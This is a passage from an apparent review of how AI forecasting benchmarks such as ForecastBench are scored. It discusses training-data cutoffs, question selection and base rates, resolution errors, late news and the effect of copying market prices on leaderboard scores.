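Both the before-and-after check and its repairs depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, and developers don't publish cutoffs for this purpose. Paleka and colleagues note that a stated cutoff indicates when the model's answers may become unreliable, but doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

Their example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model normally denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onwards. But when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, which the two governments had not announced until 8 November. The researchers say in a footnote that they cannot confirm this was leakage, because the press had been discussing a possible meeting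 since October and the model could have guessed the date.

A model can have two cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specifications page from September 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for several models, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. This date is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic trained the model on data up to July 2025, according to its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A tester who used the February date would treat five months of training data as unseen.

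Li and colleagues mistakenly treat every question that resolved from 30 June 2025 as coming after Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff. They list that cutoff as January 2026, while Douven and Anthropic's help page both give August 2025. With either date, the model could have seen some of the outcomes during training.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tried to measure cutoffs directly. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. The table gives some of their results.

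| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021; April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023; December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024; June 2024 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case for testers because it seems to have had some knowledge of events seven months after its stated cutoff. Several models have more than one drop, perhaps because developers added newer material later in training. The measured dates are also uncertain because developers often train models to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff, and a model that declines may still have read about the event, as GPT-4o possibly had.

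The cutoff can also vary by subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's public training data for documents from the US central bank and found none later than 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. They also found that quizzing a model about past events can overstate its memory, because the model may guess outcomes from general patterns. Given only a date, a model whose training data ended in 2011 could tell quarters of strong economic growth from weak ones somewhat better than chance, even for 2012 to 2024. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

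A cautious tester could use the model's release date instead of its cutoff, since the developer cannot have trained the model on events after its release unless it changed the model later. Paleka and colleagues report an exception in which the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

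### What can still get into the training data

If an outcome is still undecided at a model's training cutoff, the training data can't contain the answer, but it can contain hints. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, used only papers whose publication was decided after the model's cutoff. The authors still worried that the training data might include a notice on a researcher's website that a journal had asked for revisions, which is a strong sign of later acceptance. They found that the model's claims about which papers had been published carried no information, but excluded one paper from their analysis as a precaution. Such a hint would spoil a test of whether a model can judge a paper's quality, but a model is expected to use it in a forecasting test.

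Other people's forecasts are harder to classify. On Manifold, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many explained their reasoning. A model trained in 2024 could have had those forecasts in its training data while the outcome was still open. This isn't contamination, but Paleka and colleagues argue that it makes comparing the model with the crowd circular, because the model may be repeating what the crowd thought. It can also affect comparisons between models, if one was trained on more of these discussions than another. Models that can search the web can copy the crowd even more easily by looking up the current price.

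Long-running questions can also stay open while newer models with later training cutoffs are released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model a training cutoff of January 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1, released less than three months later, has a cutoff of June 2026. Suppose organisers posted a question in February 2026 about an event due in December. Neither model could have memorised the outcome, but Fable 5.1 could have trained on five more months of relevant news, including news from after the organisers posted the question. If it forecast better, the reason might be skill or only more recent information. Asking both models on the same day, as ForecastBench does within a round, doesn't remove this difference when they cannot search the web.

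Finally, a question stops being live once it resolves. Developers can then include the question and its outcome in the training data for their next models, whether by accident or to improve the models' forecasting. *OracleProto* (2026), a proposal for testing forecasters on past events, notes that the documentation for FutureX's archive of old questions already includes a warning that newer models may know the answers. Earlier models' forecasts from before the outcomes remain valid, but giving the same questions to a newer model is a backtest.

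## Which questions get asked, and how far base rates go

A forecasting score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, even when nobody can know the answers in advance. Organisers can use a question only if it will resolve fairly soon and a public source will settle it. If they take it from a prediction market, enough people must also have traded on it. Many questions that matter to governments and companies fail at least one of these conditions. For example, the question of whether a new tariff will weaken an alliance over the next 20 years would take too long to resolve for a leaderboard, and it is too vague for a public source to settle.

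Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. They are also all yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's work for clients involves several possible outcomes or a range of values.

Users' interests also affect which questions forecasting sites ask. Paleka and colleagues found that Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and that Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym that day. Researchers often remove personal questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters, but this also removes reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly. In each month that Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of the resolved Manifold questions had fewer than 12 forecasters, and many of those questions were reasonable.

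Stricter filtering can leave very few questions. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from prediction sites and kept 392. They dropped thinly traded questions, then used a language model to remove those that were too local or did not test forecasting, such as one titled "Daily coinflip".

### The mix of subjects on ForecastBench

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's early question bank in which the conflict database ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,402 questions. Sport made up 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions, just over half.

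Karger and colleagues drew equally from each source, so conflict questions did not dominate the test itself. Each round included about as many questions from ACLED, which had 3,220, as from DBnomics, which had 52. Dominus lists the same nine sources for the current rounds. If the system still draws equally from the five data sources, about 50 of the 500 questions (10%) come from ACLED.

The subject labels make the test look more varied than it is. The early bank had 215 Wikipedia questions under healthcare and biology. But in the code that Paleka and colleagues examined, Wikipedia questions came in only four forms: one on whether a vaccine would exist for a given disease, two on chess players' standings, and one on whether a swimmer would still hold a world record. So the healthcare questions from Wikipedia were apparently all about vaccines, and a good score on them is weak evidence of forecasting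 skill in medicine generally.

The same underlying question can also appear in several ForecastBench rounds, in effect asking for the same forecast at slightly different dates, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out. The paper uses only one round per question.

### How a template sets the difficulty

Whoever writes a question template largely determines its base rate. ACLED questions came in two forms. One asked whether a country would have more events of a certain type, such as protests, over 30 days than its average for the past year. The other asked whether it would have more than ten times that average. Both can be about the same country, but a tenfold jump is so rare that a forecaster can almost always do well on the second form by giving a probability close to zero.

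Other templates need only a little general knowledge. Every DBnomics question asked whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on the resolution date than on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster answering in early November about early February needs to know little more than that winter is colder than autumn.

Questions about share prices have the opposite problem. ForecastBench includes questions on whether a company's shares will close higher on a later date, which hardly anyone can predict reliably. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar question about Apple as an example of what to avoid, because no forecaster should regularly beat an efficient market.

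Some evidence for this comes from *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated benchmark that covers shares, commodities, electricity, weather and Polymarket events. Most of the 16 models tested failed to predict market prices better than naive baselines, such as repeating the last known price. The models predicted the direction of prices somewhat better when they rated the evidence as strong, so the task isn't entirely hopeless. But including many such questions in a test mostly adds luck to the scores.

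### When language models write the questions

Language models can write questions on a much wider range of events than templates cover. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles from autumn 2025. For each text, an AI agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact rules for resolving them. This produced 14,073 candidates. Other agents graded each candidate on quality, clarity and whether an agent could later resolve it. The researchers kept only those with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions.

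About 35% of these questions concerned regulation or US government policy, 8% concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and only 2% concerned elections. Few concerned science or technology, which the researchers attribute to starting from the news. The last filter probably contributed too, since it removed events that an AI agent would struggle to check online.

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for a backtest. A model proposed questions from groups of related articles, and a separate check scored them on whether they were clear and answerable. Of the 345 questions, 248 came from news articles and 97 came from Polymarket.

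The questions from Bosse and colleagues seem reasonably good. Outside forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample of 149, called most of the rest trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed. Stronger models also did better on the full set, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, a forecaster could exploit a pattern in the questions. Many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no, because large institutions are slow. Only 29% of all the questions resolved "yes", while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by the same amount, so that they averaged 29%, would improve its Brier score by roughly 0.006 to 0.016. GPT-5 was 0.015 behind Gemini 3 Pro, so this correction, which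 requires no thought about any particular event, could improve a score as much as switching to a better model.

### Differences between subjects

Karkar and Chopra tested four models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5 answered 84% of the geopolitics questions correctly but only 52% of the sports questions. This gap may reflect base rates rather than a better understanding of geopolitics. All four models scored between 84% and 88% on geopolitics, as one would expect if most of those questions resolved "no" and the models usually answered "no". The groups are also small, so a single question changes a score by four percentage points.

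Li and colleagues had more questions and also found large differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.126 on 115 weather questions and 0.195 on 243 sports questions. When they compared Claude models on the same questions, the largest difference was 0.009. Changing the mix of subjects could therefore change a model's score far more than releasing a new version did.

No subject was easiest for every model. Geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best subject, with a score of 0.102, and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, with 0.229. Those scores come from only 34 questions, so the difference may be largely due to chance.

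### Differences in wording

Small details of wording can also matter. Karkar and Chopra asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news articles, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered yes. With search results, most of which were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it switched to that meaning and answered no.

The instructions to the models were ambiguous too. Karkar and Chopra asked for a yes or no and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, but didn't make clear what the confidence referred to. One response was "no" with 0.85, which seems to mean 85% sure of "no". Another was "no" with 0.34, which seems to mean a 34% chance of "yes".

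This probably distorted the Brier scores. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The accuracy figures are therefore safer to use than the Brier scores.

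### What a base rate earns

If 10 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a Brier Index of 70, without any insight into particular events. Each "yes" question adds 0.9² = 0.81 and each "no" question adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the total is 8.1 + 0.9 = 9, an average of 0.09 per question.

More generally, if a share *b* of the questions resolves "yes" and the forecaster always answers *b*, the Brier score is

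*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*)

| Share resolving "yes" | Brier score of the constant forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 70 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 78 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 90 |

The forecaster doesn't need to know the base rate exactly. Answering 15% every time when the true share is 10% worsens the score by only 0.05² = 0.0025.

Contests with many candidates can fill a test with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate yes-or-no question about whether each one becomes pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0099 and the second about 0.0085, where lower is better. The difference is less than one point on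 the Brier Index, mostly because the score averages in the 95 easy questions.

In another of their examples, partial skill on toss-up questions improves the average score more than perfect prediction of rare events. In a set of 100 questions, half are like coin flips, with a base rate of 50%, and half are about rare events, with a base rate of 5%. Answering every question with the base rate for its type gives 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips gets 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the coin flips gets about 0.099.

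The second forecaster easily gets the better overall score, although many users would pay much more for the first one's ability to predict rare events such as major earthquakes. Even predicting the rare events perfectly improves the overall score by only 0.024.

This example also shows how much a forecaster can gain by recognising types of question. Overall, 27.5% of the events happen, so answering 27.5% every time would give a score of 0.199. A forecaster who can tell coin flips from rare events, but knows nothing else about the questions, improves that to 0.149.

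Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured this effect on ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Murphy built a baseline without a language model that used the market price as the forecast for market questions and the base rate for that source and question type for dataset questions.

On the dataset questions, this baseline had a Brier Index of 58.3. Cassi AI's entry scored 59.6, which was not significantly better, although a later version was the leading AI system when the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity with superforecasters. Foresight-32B did slightly worse than the baseline on the one round it entered. Two systems clearly beat the baseline. xAI's Grok 4.20 did so by 4.7 points on a single round, and Murphy's own system did so by 4.5 points over both rounds.

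Murphy's system had the best result in this comparison, scoring 62.7 on the dataset questions. Always answering 50%, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 50. Base rates alone therefore covered about two thirds of the gap between those scores. Murphy ran the system afterwards as a backtest, while the other entries were live, but this does not affect how well the baseline did against the live entries.

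### Whether base rates should count

One reply is that knowing base rates is part of forecasting. Bosse and colleagues distinguish how hard information is to find from how hard it is to judge, and note that looking up how often earthquakes occur can replace much of the intuition a forecaster would otherwise need. A system that reliably finds the right figure is useful, and penalising it for that would be odd.

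This seems right for base rates that describe the world. If an aid agency wants a routine estimate of protests in 50 countries, base rates may be most of what it needs. They are much less useful to someone who wants a warning of an unusual event, because a system that always gives the base rate will give a coup the same probability in the week before it happens as in any other week.

Some base rates apply only to a particular test. For example, the share of "no" answers among questions written by a program depends on how that program works. A forecaster who has learned this share from earlier rounds will do better in the next round, but knowing it may not help anywhere else.

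### Separating base rates from insight

The simplest remedy is to report the score of a constant forecast next to the models' scores. On the later questions in Li and colleagues' test, the constant forecast scored 0.216. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50% but significantly worse than the constant forecast. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, which was not significantly different from the constant forecast.

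This comparison slightly understates the models' skill, because nobody knew the exact share of "yes" outcomes beforehand. It can also overstate their skill on a set with several kinds of question, as the coin-flip example shows. Murphy's separate base rates for each type of question are a better standard for such sets.

Researchers can also split the Brier score into three parts, as Bosse and colleagues do:

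Brier score = calibration error − refinement + *b*(1 − *b*)

The calculation first groups forecasts of similar size, such as those between 20% and 30%. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts in each group are from the share of events that happened. Refinement measures how much that share differs between groups, so it is higher when a model is better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. A constant forecast has a refinement of zero. The last term depends only on the questions and was about 0.207 for every model in the test.

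For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calculation is 0.026 − 0.054 + 0.207 = 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro had a calibration error of 0.013 and a refinement of 0.085. About two thirds of its advantage therefore came from better separating events that happened from those that didn't, and the rest came from better calibration.

Another remedy is to choose a more balanced set of questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a plan for 100 Polymarket questions spread evenly across six subjects and, within each subject, roughly evenly across market prices from 0 to 100%. The plan leaves out contests that Polymarket splits into one question per candidate. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

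Organisers of a live evaluation can balance prices in this way, but not outcomes, because they know only the prices in advance. However, a balanced set no longer resembles the questions people usually ask. It also has fewer near-certain events, so it is a weaker test of whether a model can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

Organisers can instead keep the original mix of questions and publish separate scores for each subject or question type, as ForecastBench does for market and dataset questions. But finer divisions soon leave too few questions in each category. Li and colleagues had 1,502 later questions, but only 14 were about finance and 14 about entertainment.

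### Wrong rulings

A live evaluation also depends on someone recording the outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings. They also cite earlier work in which an automated system that searched the web got 1% to 5% of its rulings wrong.

Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions with three AI agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, and brought in a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions the system should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

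The system annulled only five of 1,499 questions, although the expert's check suggests that about 4% of them, or roughly 60, needed it. Bosse and colleagues compare that 4% favourably with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, but the 4% estimate is based on just three questions. One of the three was unresolvable only because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

Checking that something did not happen is particularly hard. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so silence is good evidence for "no". Silence is not good evidence on whether the US Treasury added at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because the answer was in a database and their searches found nothing. Errors like this would favour forecasters who lean towards "no", but the sample of 100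 is too small to show whether such errors are common.

The expert needed an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

When most events are unlikely, even a small error rate in resolving them can make a large share of the recorded "yes" outcomes wrong. Suppose 100 of 2,000 events happen, and the resolver gets 5% of those wrong and 5% of the rest wrong. It records "yes" for 95 of the events that happened, but also for 95 of the 1,900 that did not. Half of the recorded "yes" outcomes are then mistakes, and a forecaster who was rightly confident that those 95 events would not happen scores very badly on each one.

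Such errors can also reward forecasters for reporting something other than their real beliefs. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the resolver reverses a share *η* of outcomes, the chance of a recorded "yes" is

*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*

If 5% of rulings are wrong, an event that is 99% likely has a 94.1% chance of a "yes" ruling. A forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by reporting 94.1% than by reporting 99%. Under the Brier score, the gain is only (0.99 − 0.941)², or about 0.002.

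The incentive is stronger under a logarithmic score, the type Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals. The penalty under this score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. After a wrong ruling, the penalty is about 4.6 for a forecaster who reported 99% and 2.8 for one who reported 94.1%.

Paleka and colleagues work out how cautious a forecaster should be under this score if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best limit is

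*t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

With a 5% error rate, *t* is about 9%, so the forecaster should keep its reported probabilities between 9% and 91%. This lowers the expected penalty only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545. Murphy's system already uses similar limits, normally keeping the forecast from each run between 2% and 98%. Such limits reduce the penalty from both wrong rulings and the system's overconfidence, and the score alone is not enough to tell which of the two they corrected.

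## Late news and copied market prices

Even when organisers rule on every question correctly, the answer may become public before they do. Most live evaluations let models search the web, so organisers also have to consider what a forecaster can find on the day it answers. It may find the outcome, data that largely settle it, or a market price that sums up other people's forecasts.

### What a search can find

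Suppose a question asks whether a company will name a new chief executive by the end of the year, and the company does so on 3 December. The question may stay open for days until someone rules on it, and a model that answers 99% on 4 December is repeating the news rather than forecasting.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much late news can help. Its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, has models estimate 16 US economic figures every hour until the official release. As a check, the researchers let GPT-5 continue for five days after the release. GPT-5 had estimated the March 2026 unemployment rate at between 4.40% and 4.45%, but within a day of the release its estimates moved to the published 4.3%. If the benchmark had accepted answers for one more day, GPT-5 would have looked like an almost perfect forecaster.

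Partial data is harder to classify. In LiveMacroEval, models start forecasting a month's inflation in the last week of that month, when most of the price changes have happened but nobody has published the total. On 8 April 2026, two days before the release of the March figure, GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation jumped from about 2.7% to about 3%. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to a report that morning of an unexpectedly large fall in US petrol stocks, and to central bank minutes that afternoon warning of higher inflation. This explanation is plausible, though the evidence is mainly the timing. The published figure was 3.3%, so even if GPT-5 had used the news, it still had to estimate.

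Forecast error can depend heavily on how much partial data is available. For example, a question might ask for the number of protests in a 30-day month when the counts for the first 20 days are online. If the daily counts vary independently and by similar amounts, the typical error in forecasting the total falls to √(10/30), or 58%, of what it was at the start of the month.

A reasonable dividing line is whether the event that decides the question has happened and become public. Before then, finding relevant information is part of forecasting, and anyone using the forecast would want the model to do it. Afterwards, a correct answer shows only that the model can search. How much partial data to allow depends on the test's purpose. A central bank wants the best estimate it can get from incomplete monthly figures, while a researcher testing judgment about the future should close the question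 before the month begins.

A forecaster can also look up a newer market price. On ForecastBench, the freeze value is ten days old when forecasts are due. Dominus compared it with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later price 0.0767. Ten days of news and trading improved the score by about 9%, or 1.3 points on the Brier Index. A system can get this improvement by looking up the newer price, without doing any forecasting.

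That average could come from many small corrections or from a few large ones on questions that events had practically settled. When an event priced at 40% happens, its price rises to nearly 100% and its Brier score improves by about 0.36. If 67 of the 3,175 questions were like this, they would account for the whole improvement.

### When each forecaster answers

When two entrants answer the same question at different times, the later one has an advantage because it has more information. ForecastBench limits this advantage by accepting forecasts on a single day, and Metaculus closes each question to bots after an hour and a half. Even one day can be too long. If a central bank announces a decision at 2 p.m. on the due date, an entrant that submits at 11 p.m. can look it up, while one that submitted at 1 a.m. had to forecast it.

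In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested six models on all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and collected their answers closer together in time. For each match, every model received the same prompt, with files on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap (a head start in goals meant to make the two sides about even). All six answered within the same period before kickoff. The researchers accepted no later answers, since a search might have returned the score.

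Each model used its own provider's search service, and 757 of the 848 stored responses carry a flag confirming that the model searched. The flag does not record what the model found. A model that reads that morning's injury report deserves credit for it, but one that reads the latest betting odds may only be repeating them.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, limited how much their system could search as well as when. The system, Milkyway, returns to the same open question on several days and keeps short notes on how to research it, such as which source to check first. Each run may use only information that is public by then, with at most 50 uses of search and other tools per question. The last run is one day before the question resolves.

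Wei and colleagues also ran a version that kept no notes, so any improvement between its runs had to come from newer information or from chance. Using GPT-5.4, its score out of 100 rose over three days by 0.9 points on one set of 35 questions and by 7.8 points on another set of 28. When they ran the same version four times in one day on the set of 28, it scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9. That range of almost 22 points is larger than any three-day improvement in the study, including those of the version with notes. The experiment is therefore too small to show how much the extra days of news helped.

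One question shows what a later run can gain. It asked for a statistic on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Milkyway first answered 35.20 because it was looking at the wrong statistic. By the last run, it had used its notes to find the right page of a live migration website, and it answered 5.24. The version without notes was still using the wrong statistic and answered 27.18. Finding the right page is legitimate research, but most of the improvement on this question came from that, and very little came from predicting how the number would change.

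### Early and late market questions

Timing also affects comparisons between models and markets, because a market usually becomes harder to beat as its question nears resolution. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, measured this on 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. They asked ten models for forecasts at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price, and calculated

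skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Zero means the model did as well as the market price at that moment, and a positive number means it did better. The table shows the results for three of the models with web search.

| Stage of the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.085 | −0.084 |
| 25% of the way | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.250 |
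| Halfway | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.373 |
| 75% of the way | −0.165 | −0.595 | −0.510 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.960 | −0.734 |
| All stages together | −0.068 | −0.252 | −0.312 |

Claude beat the market early on and lost badly to it at the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded on a new question, so its price may not yet reflect all the public information. The study gives no margins of error and was a backtest that limited search to past dates, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The decline over time is more convincing, because nine of the ten models got steadily worse relative to the market and the tenth recovered only slightly at the end.

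A benchmark that pools early and late questions can therefore make the same forecaster look good or bad, depending on the mix. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.20 just after opening and 0.02 just before closing, and a model scores 0.167 and 0.037, so its skill is close to Claude's at both stages. The model's overall skill is +0.07 if half the questions come from each stage, but −0.32 if only a tenth come from the early stage. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that pooling can confuse the choice of questions with forecasting ability.

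The example also shows that the figures for just before closing exaggerate how much worse the late forecasts are. The late-stage skill is −0.85 even though the two Brier scores differ by only 0.017, because the market's score is so close to zero. Publishing separate results for each stage, with the plain difference in Brier scores, would avoid both problems.

### What copying the price earns

ForecastBench shows forecasters the freeze value, so they don't have to search for a price. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, used the benchmark's public data and code to calculate the score for submitting that price unchanged on market questions. As of 11 August 2026, that score was about 70.9 on the Brier Index.

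The calculation follows from the way ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On each market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. It then averages these differences, adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, which was 0.0769, and converts the total to the index. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price every time would have an average difference of zero and would score

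100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3

The freeze value is ten days older and 0.0076 worse, so submitting it would score

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions twice, once with the freeze value and once without. Dominus used those runs to calculate the median score for each condition.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
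|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Institute's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The freeze value, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The due-date price, unchanged | 72.3 |

Seeing the market price improved the result in 29 of 30 runs, usually by about 16 points. On average, though, the models that saw the price would have done better by copying it unchanged.

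The comparison shows that a market score of 68 can come almost entirely from the price in the prompt. The score of 51.5 without the price doesn't measure what AI systems can do on their own, because the baseline models have no search tools and so have no information about recent events. A system that can read the news should do better, even without seeing a price.

Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries (75%) on ForecastBench's main leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied the freeze value. In a stricter test, none of 527 entries did significantly better than the due-date price after a correction for the number of tests.

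These figures are Dominus's own, but anyone can repeat the calculation because the institute's data and code are public. Dominus credits the institute with reporting the main effect first. The original ForecastBench paper had already noted that the best models on market questions had all been given the crowd's forecast.

### Why a matching forecast does not prove copying

Some systems' forecasts are very close to the market's. Dominus counted how often the leading 30 entries came within half a percentage point of a market price. An anonymous entry called red-lizard did so 67% of the time, and another called blue-turtle did so 58% of the time. Of 531 sets of forecasts, nine had a nearly perfect correlation with the price (above 0.99).

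Good forecasters should often agree with a good market, especially when so many of ForecastBench's market questions are close to certain. If a question asks whether a prime minister with a secure majority will leave office this week, two people who have never spoken may both answer 1%. Many questions like this produce a suspiciously high correlation and many near-identical forecasts, even if nobody copies anything.

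Teams don't have to publish their prompts, so outsiders also can't tell whether an entrant with a matching number used the freeze value, looked up the current price, or read the same news as the traders. Dominus therefore describes the figures only as a measure of resemblance. Copying could also score slightly above 70.9, because a system that looks up the price on the day it answers could get close to 72.3.

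Using the market price isn't necessarily copying it. The superforecasters also saw the price on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A program that merely repeated the price would give the same forecast, but this person had considered the price and agreed with it.

The clearest evidence would come from running each system with and without the price, as the institute does with its own models, but outside entries have no such paired runs. A system with web search would also need to be blocked from market websites during the run without the price, or it could look the price up.

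When a forecaster answers repeatedly, researchers can instead study how its answers change over time. Zhao and colleagues used three tests based on such changes to check whether the models in LiveMacroEval copied professional forecasts. They compared the models' forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, which is the median forecast in a survey of economists, and with estimates from regional branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

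If the models were copying the professional forecast, their estimates should have moved towards it as the release approached. The median gap between their last estimates and the Bloomberg consensus was 0.42 times the size of a typical surprise in the official figures, about the same as two weeks earlier. The models' estimates should also have changed when the professionals changed theirs, but the daily changes had a median correlation of 0.11, ignoring sign, and were in opposite directions as often as in the same one. GPT-5's largest revisions also did not cluster around the times when the Federal Reserve branches updated their estimates.

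These results make plain copying unlikely, but a model could still have started from a published forecast and adjusted it. The instructions told the models to search for expert consensus. A model that always added its own adjustment to the consensus would keep a steady gap from it and pass the first test.

### Scoring the edge over the market

Paleka and colleagues suggest that benchmarks openly give every system the human crowd's forecast and measure how much better the system does than the crowd. Nobody would then need to detect copying. People on forecasting sites can also see the current price, but they have a reason to improve on it.

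For a question with market price *m*, forecast *f* and outcome *o*, the edge in Brier terms is

(*m* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)²

A forecaster who submits the market price gets exactly zero. If the true chance of the event is *p*, the expected edge is

(*m* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²

so it is positive only when the forecast is closer than the price to the true chance. The forecaster can't change *m*, so its best strategy is still to report what it believes.

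ForecastBench already makes this subtraction for market questions, using the price on the due date. It then adds a constant and converts the result to the index, which hides the zero point. Dominus recommends drawing the copier's score as a line on the leaderboard and reporting the difference itself. The line would need regular updates because the copier's score depends on which questions have resolved.

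Even a useful edge over the market is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance, the true chance is 55%, and a forecaster predicts 55%. The forecaster gains 0.0475 if the event happens and loses 0.0525 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.0025, about a twentieth of the gain or loss on a single question.

The edge also depends on the market, since the *TimeSeek* results suggest that new markets with few traders are easier to beat than established ones. Many important questions have no market, and on ForecastBench this remedy doesn't help with the half of the test that comes from databases.

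A single average can also hide where a model is useful. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. Among these disagreements, Claude was on the right side in 81% of the 68 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where it was within 10 points of 0 or 100%. The cases overlap because Lee and colleagues sampled each market five times, but they suggest relying on the model when the price is near 50% and on the market when the price is near 0 or 100%.

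### Tests against bookmakers and economists

In WorldCup Arena, the models picked the correct result (home win, away win or draw) in 63.9% of matches on average, about the same as the 64.4% from always picking the bookmaker's favourite. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did better than this strategy, by two matches out of 104. The models chose the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches, so they had few chances to do better or worse.

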